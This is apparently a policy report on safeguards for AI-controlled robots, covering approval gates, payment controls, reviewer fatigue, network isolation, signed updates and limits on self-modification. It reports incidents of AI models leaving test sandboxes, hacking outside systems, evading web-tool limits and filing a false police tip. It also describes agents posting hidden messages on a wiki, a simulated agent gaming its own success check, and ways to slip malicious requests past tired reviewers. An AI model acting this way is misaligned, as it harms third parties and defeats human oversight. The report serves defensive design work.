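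The published description sets no expiry time for an approval and does not limit it to one use. Its sample configuration requires approval for all manipulation, which would make chores such as washing up impractical. Another RCAN check blocks manipulation when the model's reported confidence is below 0.90. The model that the check is supposed to restrain supplies that number, so a confidently wrong model will pass. An open-source program runs the protocol on real robots, but its developers have not yet published measurements of the gates' speed or reliability.

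### Deciding which actions are consequential

A consequential action is one that needs approval under a given rule because it is costly, dangerous or hard to reverse. The rule could use any of five criteria. The table applies each to a household robot that empties a desk drawer into a bin bag and a laboratory robot that dilutes a concentrated acid.

| Criterion | Emptying the drawer | Diluting the acid |
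|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Needs approval before the rubbish leaves the house | Needs approval, but so does every other mixing step |
| Force | No approval: paper is light | No approval: handling a pipette takes little force |
| Money | No approval: old papers have no price | No approval: the acid is cheap |
| Hazardous material | No approval, unless the robot notices an old battery | Needs approval every time |
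| People affected | Depends on whose papers they are | Depends on who is in the room |

Reversibility works best in the home as a test for when a robot should request authorisation. If the robot throws away a letter, the owner can take it back out of the rubbish bag until the bag goes out for collection. The robot can therefore make one request just before it takes the bag out, with photographs of the contents, instead of asking about every item.

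In the laboratory, a list of hazardous materials is a more useful criterion than irreversibility, because almost no mixing can be undone. The list still needs a threshold for quantity or concentration, or the reviewer will spend most of the day approving routine dilutions. Force is not a useful criterion for either task, although it matters for a robot that lifts patients. The number of people affected is probably the hardest criterion to apply, since the robot would have to know who is nearby and who owns what.

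None of the five covers privacy. Yan (2026) fills this gap for software agents in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which uses everyday categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by reversibility and impact. It blocks a list of dangerous actions, permits a list of low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. Sending unlisted actions to a person matters for a general-purpose robot, which will often propose actions that nobody has classified.

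Classification can also introduce errors. Yan used a language model to sort 120 software tools by their names and descriptions, then simulated rules that banned a whole category. The sorting let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped, and Yan judges it too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own. A robot also has to identify physical hazards, such as recognising that a clear liquid in a beaker is acid.

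People may disagree about which actions are risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three language-model "reviewers" with different attitudes to risk label 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Language models are a weak substitute for human reviewers, but the gap suggests that a law requiring approval for "risky" actions would lead to very different approval requirements in practice. Inspectors could much more easily check compliance with a list of named actions and thresholds.

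### Harmful sequences of harmless steps

A robot pours bleach into a bucket to clean the bathroom floor, and an hour later it adds an acidic descaler to the same bucket. The mixture releases chlorine gas, but an owner might approve each request without hesitation because both products are normally used in bathrooms.

A gate that checks each action separately will miss this. It needs a record of what is already in the bucket and a rule about what must not be added. Purchases need similar treatment, because ten payments of £45 each fall below a £50 approval threshold. Turan cites several research tools that check whole sequences of actions by software agents, though his own gate checks actions one at a time. Such tools can detect only the dangerous combinations that somebody has listed or that a model can infer. If two robots in a home each carry out half the sequence, the gate also has to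 combine their records.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed when someone denies a request. A robot that is refused permission to mix two products in a bucket might next propose mixing them in the sink. The gate should therefore record the outcome the person refused as well as the particular action.

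### How money extends a robot's reach

A robot confined to a flat can still pay someone to act outside it. It could order parts, hire a courier or rent computing power, and a geofence would not detect any of this. Payment is also the usual way to get people to act, and the Physical AI Safety Institute considers getting people to act easier for today's AI systems than controlling a robot.

The clearest example is a robot artist linked to MIT, described in *Gaka-chu* (Castelló Ferrer, Berman and colleagues, 2022). The robot, an industrial arm in a work area of about 6.5 square metres, ran from March to September 2021. Its software looked up the day's most popular Google search, translated it into Japanese, had the arm paint the characters, and then auctioned the painting for cryptocurrency. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money when set conditions are met, handled the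 sales and purchases.

The robot sold four paintings, bought art supplies and repaid its initial investors. A human assistant arranged shipping and set up new canvases. *Self-employment for autonomous robots using smart contracts* (2022), by the same group, adds that the robot used its income to pay for human help.

Castelló Ferrer and colleagues call the robot economically autonomous, but it had little discretion over its spending. When its count of canvases fell to one, the program ordered canvases, paint and brushes from an art shop. It had, in effect, an approved payee and a fixed shopping list. Even so, the robot arm got goods into and out of the building without leaving its corner. The researchers suggest that later robots might buy electricity, spare parts, training data and skilled human labour. A capable AI model choosing freely among those would be much harder to contain.

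### Controls on spending

Several limits used in banking could apply to a robot's payments. A bank or payment company should enforce them, because a hijacker may control the robot's own software.

**Spending caps** limit the amount a robot can spend on each purchase and in a day. A cap of £50 a day stops a hijacked robot from emptying its owner's account, but someone who hijacks 1,000 such robots could still spend £50,000 a day. Caps do much less to limit physical danger than financial loss, since bleach and descaler cost only a few pounds.

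A list of approved payees prevents the robot from paying strangers. The control is weak when a payee is a large marketplace, because approving the marketplace approves everything on it. Approving a site for hiring odd-job workers is worse, because the robot could then hire people to act for it outside the home.

**Signed purchase mandates** specify what the buyer wants, the maximum price and a deadline, and carry the buyer's cryptographic signature. A shop or bank can check the mandate without trusting the robot. The signature proves that somebody used the buyer's key, but not that they understood the order. The order should also appear on the owner's phone, because a hijacked robot could show an order for bread on its own screen while submitting one for solvent.

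**Two-person approval** requires two people to approve a request on separate devices, which protects against one stolen phone or one careless tap. Somebody who lives alone has no second person to ask, and a second reviewer adds little if they assume the first has checked. It makes most sense for rare requests, such as those involving large payments or hazardous chemicals.

Agent-payment protocols already use some of these ideas. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as published in September 2025, records consent in signed mandates. A buyer who is present signs the final basket and its price, while one who will be absent signs an intent in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent completes the purchase within them. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released the same month, uses a payment token that works only for one seller, up to a set amount and for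 a set period.

Their designers had online shopping in mind. A mandate can prove that the owner agreed to buy descaler, but not that they agreed to what the robot then did with it. Advance consent is also only as precise as its wording. Approval for "cleaning supplies up to £40" would cover both bottles in the bathroom example.

### The number of reviewers

Suppose a company reviews requests for 1,000 robots. Each robot sends 20 requests a day, and each decision takes 30 seconds:

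1,000 × 20 × 30 seconds = 600,000 seconds, or about 167 hours a day

That takes 21 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Covering all seven days takes about 29 people working 40-hour weeks. Requests will also bunch together. If half arrive during four hours in the evening, the company needs 21 reviewers at their desks for those hours.

Owners could review their own robots' requests in about ten minutes a day. This is cheaper, but owners have no training and are sometimes asleep when a request arrives.

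The larger difficulty is sustaining reviewers' attention, since a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each decision makes 960 in an eight-hour shift. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster than people can review what they do, and warns that this can happen long before anything visibly fails.

### Evidence of rubber-stamping

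Most of the evidence comes from software agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

In a more informative test, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Anthropic findings relayed by Hyrax, a software blog. They stopped roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer in the staffing example would reach 50 prompts in 25 minutes. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default in its own product, so the results need independent replication.

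Yan found a better but still poor result among people outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. About a third let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass that the user hadn't requested. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the session lasted only about 11 minutes. Some participants may have liked the extra help, particularly as the money wasn't real.

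Unclear approval prompts also contribute to failures of human review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often review works. A robot's request could be just as unclear if it showed the owner a list of joint angles instead of a picture and a plain sentence describing the action.

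Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people also get worse at oversight over time, because they come to trust the system even when it is wrong and lose the skills they need to take over. The paper is a position piece that draws on automation research, and it includes no measurements of people who review robots' actions.

An attacker could exploit tired reviewers by hiding a malicious request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, after 50 harmless requests, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with a gate that sent 88% of routine actions to a person, and never with one that sent 26%. Turan programmed the simulated reviewer to become less reliable after 25 requests, so the experiment illustrates the danger but does not measure it in real people.

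### Ways to ask less often

The usual response is to ask people to review only the decisions that need their attention. In a version of the same simulation with a more resilient reviewer, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the gate sent every action to the reviewer, and 22% got through when it sent 72% of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a tiered system at Amazon Web Services, where some actions need only a confirmation and others return control to a person who can change the details.

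A robot's gate could allow routine actions, send those with moderate risks to the owner and send those with severe risks to trained staff. If this cut the requests to staff from 20 per robot to two, 13 reviewers could handle the fleet of 1,000 and spend three minutes on each decision. But nobody would review a dangerous action that the gate had classed as routine.

Letting users set the tiers worked badly in Yan's study. Before the day began, another group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four categories. The share of unrequested behaviour they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until an action came up, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They still felt about as much in control as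 the other groups.

Pre-approved task bundles look more promising. The owner approves a whole job once, such as cleaning the bathroom before noon with two named products and no purchases, and the gate requests approval again only for steps outside it. Listing both products together also gives the owner or the gate a chance to notice the chlorine problem. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, and infers that they read plans more carefully, though plans may also just contain more to disagree with. Bundles have to be narrow, because practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked while staying within the permitted workspace.

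Whichever method a company chooses, it can test its reviewers by slipping requests known to be dangerous into the queue, making sure the robot can't carry them out, and counting how many the reviewers refuse. An inspector could run the same test late in a shift, when reviewers are most likely to be tired.

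## Limits on internet access, remote commands and updates

An owner at work can approve a robot's request only if the robot has a connection, and an attacker may be able to use the same connection. Researchers have proposed limits on which networks a robot may join, who may command it remotely and how it receives software updates. The RAND paper has the most complete set of proposals, which are not legally binding.

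### What a robot uses a connection for

A robot depends on many things outside its own body. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on robots run by large AI models, lists cloud services, communication channels, stored memory and outside tools, among other things. The table covers the main uses of a robot's network connection.

| Use | What the robot loses without it |
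|---|---|
| Cloud inference, which means running a model on a distant server | Its planner, if that runs in the cloud. It may finish the current step but can't work out a new task |
| Software updates | Repairs, including for security flaws that attackers already know about |
| Remote human operation | Help with tasks it can't do alone |
| Data upload | Very little at first. The maker loses recordings it uses to improve its models and investigate accidents |
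| Maps | News of closed areas and rearranged rooms |
| Emergency commands | Any way for people to stop it from a distance |

Some robots on sale could not do their whole job offline. A lawyer writing on Mondaq, a legal news site, estimates that NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid from 1X Technologies, is 60–70% autonomous. The rest, about a third of what the robot can do, requires a connection to a person in California who operates it with a virtual-reality headset and can see into the buyer's home.

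Remote operation also lets an attacker do the most, because someone who steals the operator's login can see inside the house and handle things in it. The robot can't easily detect whether a person or an AI agent is sending the commands, so a rule that allows only human operators depends on the operating company to check who is at the controls.

An attacker can also influence a robot without sending it any commands. Gong and colleagues point out that a compromised cloud service can feed false information to the robot's model, which then selects a harmful action.

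### Weaknesses in robots already on sale

Security researchers have found serious weaknesses in robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. In 2025, two of them reported that its Go1 robot dog shipped with an apparent backdoor that let anyone spy on customers around the world, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The public vulnerability listing rated the problem critical and identified the software component that owners should disable.

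A flaw disclosed that September affected the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect a Unitree robot to Wi-Fi. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that an attacker within radio range could take complete control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. An infected robot could then find and infect others nearby without human help. Red Hot Cyber reports that an attacker could also block firmware updates, which would stop the owner from repairing the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, scores the flaw at 7.3 out of 10. It traces the firmware of all Unitree's models to the same original code, which helps explain why the flaw affected four of them.

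According to Red Hot Cyber, the researchers had contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company reportedly stopped replying in July. Nine days after the public disclosure, Unitree announced that it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update, according to Pandaily.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over the G1 EDU humanoid. One of them also starts over Bluetooth, and it reaches the computer that controls walking. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports Laflamme's statement that Unitree had corrected how its cloud service checks who owns a robot. The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware release fixed either flaw.

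Vulnerability records list models and software versions, not units sold, so the number of exposed robots is unclear. Every robot of an affected model that still runs the old firmware could be exposed. These cases involve only one maker, Unitree. Its cheapest humanoid costs $4,900, so independent researchers can easily buy one and take it apart, and the company's record may partly reflect closer scrutiny.

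### The RAND restrictions

Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning unauthorised wireless reception. The ban would have kept attackers from using the Bluetooth flaw if owners had set up their robots by cable. It would also stop one robot from infecting another by radio. It would not stop someone who uses a stolen operator login, plugs a device into the robot, or misleads its cameras with a printed sign. Because the ban covers only reception, a compromised robot could still broadcast what it sees.

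The main exception to the ban is an encrypted channel for authorised human controllers, which Vermeer and colleagues would make compulsory. They compare these controllers to air traffic controllers directing pilots. The robot controllers could guide a robot away from a hazard, or take over one that is malfunctioning or hijacked.

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages on the robot's remote command channel, and a check on the sender's identity keeps them from forging commands. Neither protects against a dishonest authorized sender or a flaw in the software that processes the messages. A hijacker who controls the robot's main computer could switch the channel off, unless the channel connects to a separate safety controller.

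The paper proposes allowing software updates only when the robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. Robots have to charge regularly, so they would still get regular updates, and a faulty update could not arrive while a robot was carrying something. Attackers would also find it harder to insert malware during an update because they could no longer do it wirelessly.

Robots that accept updates only through a charging station are still exposed if the station is online. An attacker who controls the server that supplies the station can reach every robot at its next charge, and a shared station in a warehouse could infect one robot after another. Urgent fixes also have to wait until the robot charges. A robot that charges every night may work for most of a day with a flaw that attackers already know about, and a robot whose batteries staff swap by hand may never plug in.

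### When the maker or its server is compromised

None of these restrictions blocks malicious software from the maker, because the maker is an authorised source. The Go1 shipped with a backdoor already installed.

A break-in at the update server is easier to deal with if the maker keeps its signing key somewhere else. The robot will reject any software without a valid signature, so the attacker can send only releases that the maker has already signed. They could still send an old release with known flaws, or withhold new ones. To guard against both, the robot can refuse any version older than the one it has and warn its owner when no update has arrived for a long time.

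A signature on an update gives no protection if an attacker has the signing key or the maker is dishonest. The robot could require a second signature from an independent testing body, so that an attacker would have to compromise two organisations. The maker could also send each update to 1% of the fleet and wait a few days before sending it to the rest, although malicious code can be written to stay inactive for longer.

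Independent testers would find AI models much harder to check than ordinary code. Gong and colleagues describe research on poisoned training that plants a backdoor in a robot's action model. Such a model can behave normally until a trigger appears, and testers can't reliably find the trigger by inspecting the billions of numbers that make up the model. Limiting what an update may change would reduce the damage a bad one could do, but it would not reveal the trigger.

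### From full isolation to open access

A robot's owner or a regulator could choose among several degrees of isolation.

| Degree | What the robot can still do | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Work with its on-board models and stored maps | Known flaws stay unrepaired, and nobody can stop it remotely |
| Wired updates only | Work on board and receive repairs while charging | A compromised station, server or maker |
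| Wired updates and one-way data export | Also send out accident records and training data | Leaks of household recordings |
| Approved destinations only | Use a cloud planner, live maps and remote operators | A compromised service on the approved list, or misuse of a legitimate one |
| Open access | Use any website or online tool | Malicious instructions from any site, and contact with anyone |

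One-way export needs special hardware, commonly an optical cable with a light source at the robot's end and only a light sensor at the other, so no data can travel back. Ordinary internet transfers rely on replies to confirm that data arrived. The robot can't receive these replies, so it has to send each file several times or add extra data for correcting errors.

A one-way outgoing link keeps commands out but does not protect privacy. According to Mondaq, home robots can record conversations, people's faces, video of every room and a 3D map of the floor plan. *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*, a second-hand report from Ammon News, is weak evidence that such transfers happen, but a one-way link would allow them.

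A list of approved destinations is probably the most practical choice for a robot that needs the cloud. It must also limit what the robot can send to each one. In 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents used a little-known German wiki as a message board during a web research task. Investigators found about 18,000 of their posts, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and OpenAI confirmed the incident. A research agent may reasonably need to read a wiki, but if it can also edit the wiki, it can leave messages there. A kitchen robot that needs a recipe site should therefore be able to fetch its pages but not post comments.

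### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Several incidents in 2026 tested how reliable isolation is, though they involved software agents rather than robots. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for cases where Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed.

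Claude models compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models did not need to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it online. Anthropic later explained that the test instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access.

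During evaluations, one AI model published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems in about an hour. Another scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was not part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the affected organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them. A later search covered far more material, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four incidents in total, all in evaluations built by the same partner.

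The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on in its own tests, and the models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks testers to block every outside connection except the one to the model's own service, and to check that the block works before each evaluation. Before the real runs, testers should also have the model search for ways out of the test environment, with the internet off and ideally inside a second contained environment. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying that it has no access, because a false claim of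 this kind may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool, and in one case sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police system marked the tip as spam in July, and that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but the police department called the delay unacceptable.

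Anthropic responded by cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had previously done this only for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. Access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Search Engine Journal, new safeguards blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them. This was a fairly easy test because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

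These reports can't show how often a robot would misuse a connection, because many of the agents were taking hacking tests with some of their safeguards removed, and most of the details come from the companies themselves. The reports are better evidence that isolation can fail unnoticed. A company with its own security staff believed its tests were offline when they were not, and a household is even less likely to notice a wrong setting on its robot.

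A robot without a radio can't join a network by mistake. If a robot has a radio, an outside tester could put it in a radio-shielded room, offer it an open Wi-Fi network and record everything it transmits. The tester could then connect it normally for a week and compare the addresses it contacts with the approved list. Updates can change the settings, so the tester would need to repeat both tests after them.

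### Models on board and the computing they need

Moving the planner onto the robot removes one of the main reasons for a permanent connection. The robot can keep working in a basement with no signal, its video no longer has to go to a remote server for planning, and an attacker can't mislead it by compromising a cloud planner. It still needs a way to receive updates and emergency commands.

The robot also needs a powerful computer, which a hijacker could use to run a capable model. This brings the robot closer to the worst case in the RAND paper.

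Vermeer and colleagues propose a principle of least functionality, which would give a robot only as much processing power as its tasks require. They also suggest banning AGI from robot controllers, which would run narrower AI for navigation and particular tasks. A more general AI could produce that software elsewhere. But a general-purpose robot's tasks are hard to list in advance, and the less its own model can do, the more often it will need help over a network.

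A hospital could compromise by running the planner on a server in its own building, with no route to the internet. The robots would need less onboard computing power, and any robot that left the building would lose its planner. An attacker would have to get into the hospital's network first, which is harder than reaching a robot directly but still quite possible. Few households would want to maintain such a server.

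### A stop signal that attackers could also send

If a faulty update makes 10,000 robots dangerous, the authorities will want to stop them all with one order, which only robots with a receiver can get. But if every robot has a receiver, anyone who steals the key used to sign the order can command all 10,000.

The RAND proposals would ban most wireless reception but require receivers for human control and safe shutdown. Vermeer and colleagues treat the control channel as an exception to the ban, but do not explain how to prevent it from becoming an attacker's best target.

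What an attacker could do through a remote channel depends on which commands it carries. If the channel lets a controller steer the robot, a thief with the right key could steer it too. A stop channel would be more limited. It would use a small radio receiver, with no transmitter, connected only to the safety controller, and the only order it could pass on would be "stop". An attacker who took over this channel could stop the robot but could not make it pick up a knife.

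The order would need a digital signature, which each robot would check with a public key. That key can't create signatures, so taking a robot apart would not reveal how to forge the order. As with an owner's approval, a unique number and a deadline would stop anyone from reusing an old order.

False stops could still hurt people. A robot might be supporting a patient when the order arrives, and stopping every robot in a hospital at once could be an attack in itself. The harm depends on how safely each robot stops. Separate keys for each region would limit how many robots one stolen key could affect. Requiring two organisations to sign a fleet-wide order would make theft harder but would add some delay in an emergency.

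Another weakness of a receive-only channel is that the authorities get no confirmation that a robot received the order. Someone who wants a hijacked robot to keep going can jam the signal or wrap the antenna in foil.

Expiring permission would stop a hijacked robot even if an attacker jammed its signals. The robot would work only while it held a signed message allowing it to continue, and would stop when the message expired. If permission lasted an hour, a hijacked robot could work for at most an hour after the authorities stopped renewing its permission. But any network failure longer than an hour would stop every robot that relied on the network for renewal, and an attacker could cause the same result by jamming.

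Permission to operate could instead last a day and renew through the charging cable. This method needs no radio and fits well with wired-only updates. Daily renewal would be too slow to stop an attack in progress, but it would limit how long a stolen or hijacked robot could stay in use. Like a geofence monitor, the permission check would have to run on the safety controller.

For a home robot that can work without remote operators, a receive-only stop channel combined with daily permission looks like the best compromise. An attacker would most likely cause a false stop, which is usually less dangerous than taking control of the robot's arms. A channel that can steer the robot makes more sense in a warehouse, where trained staff can see what it is doing. The choice matters less for a robot like NEO, because its operators already have a link that can move its hands, and that link would be a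 better target for an attacker.

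## Limits on self-modification and on control of manufacturing

Restrictions on updates control the software a robot receives from outside, but a robot could also modify itself. It might learn from its work, write itself a new skill, alter its safety settings or replace part of its body. Robots that can make such changes to each other also have some of the abilities needed to build new robots.

Most limits on self-modification and on control of manufacturing are written down but not applied in practice. In any case, most humanoids do not modify themselves. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually train a model and leave it unchanged after deployment. But the robot's surroundings and body keep changing, which can reduce its performance, so researchers are working on robots that continue to learn.

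### Four ways a robot can change itself

| Change | Example | Main restraint | What the restraint can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning during use | Adjusting its grip after dropping a plate | Frozen weights, meaning that the numbers that make up the model stay as the maker tested them | Memories and notes stored outside the model |
| Installing a skill | Adding a program for folding shirts | Signed software and staged testing, with a way back to the old version | Faults that the tests do not reveal |
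| Changing firmware or safety settings | Raising its own top speed | A signature from somebody outside the robot's control | Other updates that change what a setting means |
| Altering the body | Swapping a soft gripper for a stronger one | Sealed parts | Wear, and tools the robot simply picks up |

An inspector can check that a robot's weights haven't changed by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model on the robot and comparing it with the maker's. But a robot with frozen weights can still save notes and skills that affect what it does next. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on software agents whose safety training weakened as they accumulated self-written memories. They also find that researchers increasingly put new learning into small add-on modules, which are easier to reverse than changes to the main model. A rule that froze only the main weights would still allow changes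 to those modules.

A stricter rule could treat every saved skill as software that needs approval and let the robot store only facts, such as where the owner keeps the cups. The distinction is hard to maintain, because "the owner likes the back door open" is both a fact and an instruction.

Signatures can control which skills a robot installs only if the robot does not hold the signing key, because a robot that can sign its own programs can install anything it writes. The maker, the owner or a testing body has to keep the key, so that the robot can propose a skill but cannot install it alone.

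Safety settings need the same protection, and they can also become wrong when nobody edits them. Suppose the action model outputs a number between 0 and 1, the motion controller multiplies it by 1 m/s to set the speed, and a safety rule caps the number at 0.5. If an update changes the multiplier to 2 m/s, the same rule allows 1 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a real version of this problem and recommends marking safety checks as out of date whenever a component they depend on changes.

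Changes to the robot's body get the least attention. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that has a new gripper but whose internal model still predicts how the old one would behave. They would allow the robot only small updates until it had gathered experience with the new gripper. Any check that simulates the robot depends on an accurate model of its body, and ordinary wear can make that model wrong even if no part is replaced. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that current safeguards largely overlook this problem.

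### Testing an update before the robot relies on it

In staged testing, an update first runs in an isolated software environment, then controls a real robot within tight limits, and only then goes into normal use. Luo and colleagues recommend this order and stress that success in simulation can't prove that physical contact will be safe.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a series of checks on updates to a robot. Testers would reject any update that changes too much at once, because small changes are easier to notice and reverse. They would try the remaining updates in simulation, confirm that the robot has kept every safety-critical skill, and check that its goals still match those of its owner and operator. People could pause the process and put some components, such as a proven walking controller, off limits. The check for lost skills matters because a robot's average score can rise even as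 it loses a skill it rarely uses, such as catching itself on a staircase. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid that enforces this check.

An update must not be able to change the component that judges it. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated system called SEAR, in which an AI agent explored tasks on its own. In one run, with no attacker involved, the agent saved a faulty program for recognising success. Of the 699 later attempts that the program marked as successful, 91% had actually failed. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in similar runs without the faulty program.

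Screening a robot's updates can improve its performance as well as its safety. In another simulated study in the same survey, an AI optimiser repeatedly revised the software around a robot's model. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds, while accepting only those that outperformed the current version raised its success rate from 51% to 67%.

A gate on updates can also be too strict. In a simplified pushing task, one cautious rule blocked every update. In separate runs, a system that adopted every update learned better than either of two gated systems. The task was synthetic, so the results are weak evidence of how strict a gate on a real robot should be.

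Rollback, which restores an earlier version, is the usual remedy when a bad update gets through. The robot may need to restore several components together, since an old grasping skill may not work with a newer memory format. As Luo and colleagues point out, rollback can't repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper. Limits on what a new version may touch must therefore be in place before its first physical trial.

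### An experiment with an update gate

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (April 2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues measured what a gate catches and its drawbacks. The paper also describes the experiment in which a software envelope stopped the robot arms, but the envelope was not active in the gate tests.

The researchers used a simulated task in which two arms fit a peg into a hole. They ran the training four times with different random seeds (starting numbers for the random parts of training). Each run had 13 rounds, and each round produced a candidate update. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the researchers damaged the candidate by adding random noise to its parameters.

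The gate tested the candidate and the current version in 30 new trials each. It admitted the candidate if its average reward, a score for progress on the task, was no more than 10% below the current version's. For comparison, the researchers repeated the four runs with no gate, and again with only a rollback system, which admitted every candidate and restored the previous version when the reward fell more than 15% below its recent median.

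The gate rejected all 12 damaged updates. This was an easy test, because the researchers had chosen a level of damage that would cause losses of well over 10%, and the measured losses ranged from 16% to 36.4%. Without a gate, the damaged updates reduced the reward by 14.5% on average, and further training usually repaired the loss in about one round. Rollback caught nine of the 12. It missed all three in one run, where each drop stayed within the 15% allowance.

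The gate also rejected an average of 22.5% of the clean candidates, the ones the researchers had not damaged, with a standard deviation of 26.3 percentage points between runs. Each run had ten clean candidates. The gate rejected none of them in two runs, four in another and five in the remaining one. Four runs are too few to predict what a fifth would do. Qin and colleagues attribute the spread to the random seeds but don't establish why two of the runs were so different. Training may have been less steady in those two.

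They do not count these rejections as errors, although they label them "False rejections" in one table. A clean candidate is only one to which nobody added noise, and ordinary training can also make a robot worse. The experiment had no independent measure of which candidates were improvements, so the nine rejections could have been correct, mistaken or a mixture.

For a regulator, the result supports testing updates before release instead of relying on rollback afterwards. It does not show that such a gate makes a robot safe. The gate measured progress on the task, so it could have passed an update that worked faster by swinging an arm close to people. Random noise is also a much cruder fault than a hidden trigger planted by an attacker.

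The rule could also let a robot get worse gradually. Each version may score up to 10% below the one before, so five 10% drops in a row would leave the robot at 59% of its original score. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version would prevent this.

Real trials would also be slow. Deciding on one update takes 60 trials, and at two minutes each, including putting the objects back, that is two hours of robot time.

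### AI that writes software for robots

Vermeer and colleagues suggest prohibiting AGI from building or downloading robot controllers, the software that drives a robot, without direct human authorisation and supervision. The rule, which they offer as an example for policymakers, is meant to prevent a very capable AI from reprogramming robots.

Since the same list lets an AGI produce the narrower software that runs on a robot, the proposal in effect requires human approval. The rule would apply wherever the AGI runs, including on a distant server.

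Regulators would have to decide how much of the process counts as building a controller. A system called Eureka uses a language model to write reward functions, the code that scores a robot's attempts during training. According to Nguyen and colleagues, its reward functions did better than ones written by experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. The language model's code determined what the controllers learned to do, although the model did not write the controllers themselves. A rule covering only the finished controller would therefore exclude the reward functions, while one covering every contribution from an AI would apply to a good deal of current robotics research if regulators extended it to today's models. Regulators also have no agreed test for when a model counts as AGI.

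Human authorisation is more meaningful for code that people can read than for trained models. An engineer can read a page of reward code but can't check a model's weights in the same way. Approval of a trained controller therefore has to rest on test results, so the independence of the tests matters more than the human sign-off.

Luo and colleagues suggest a technical way to make the requirement easier to enforce. The AI that proposes changes would have only the files, tools and network access it needs for the current experiment. A separately controlled service would decide what goes onto the robots and control emergency stops and workspace limits. For every change, the developer would record which model proposed it, what it altered, how it performed in tests and what was decided. An outsider could test the arrangement by giving the AI a harmless program and asking it to install it without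 approval.

### Hands that can reach the restraints

Software permissions do not stop a robot from using tools to alter its own hardware. Alt and colleagues argue that a robot with access to its hardware could remove its guardrails, and could also change its body in ways that earn reward without doing the intended task. They present this as a risk and don't cite a case of a robot doing it.

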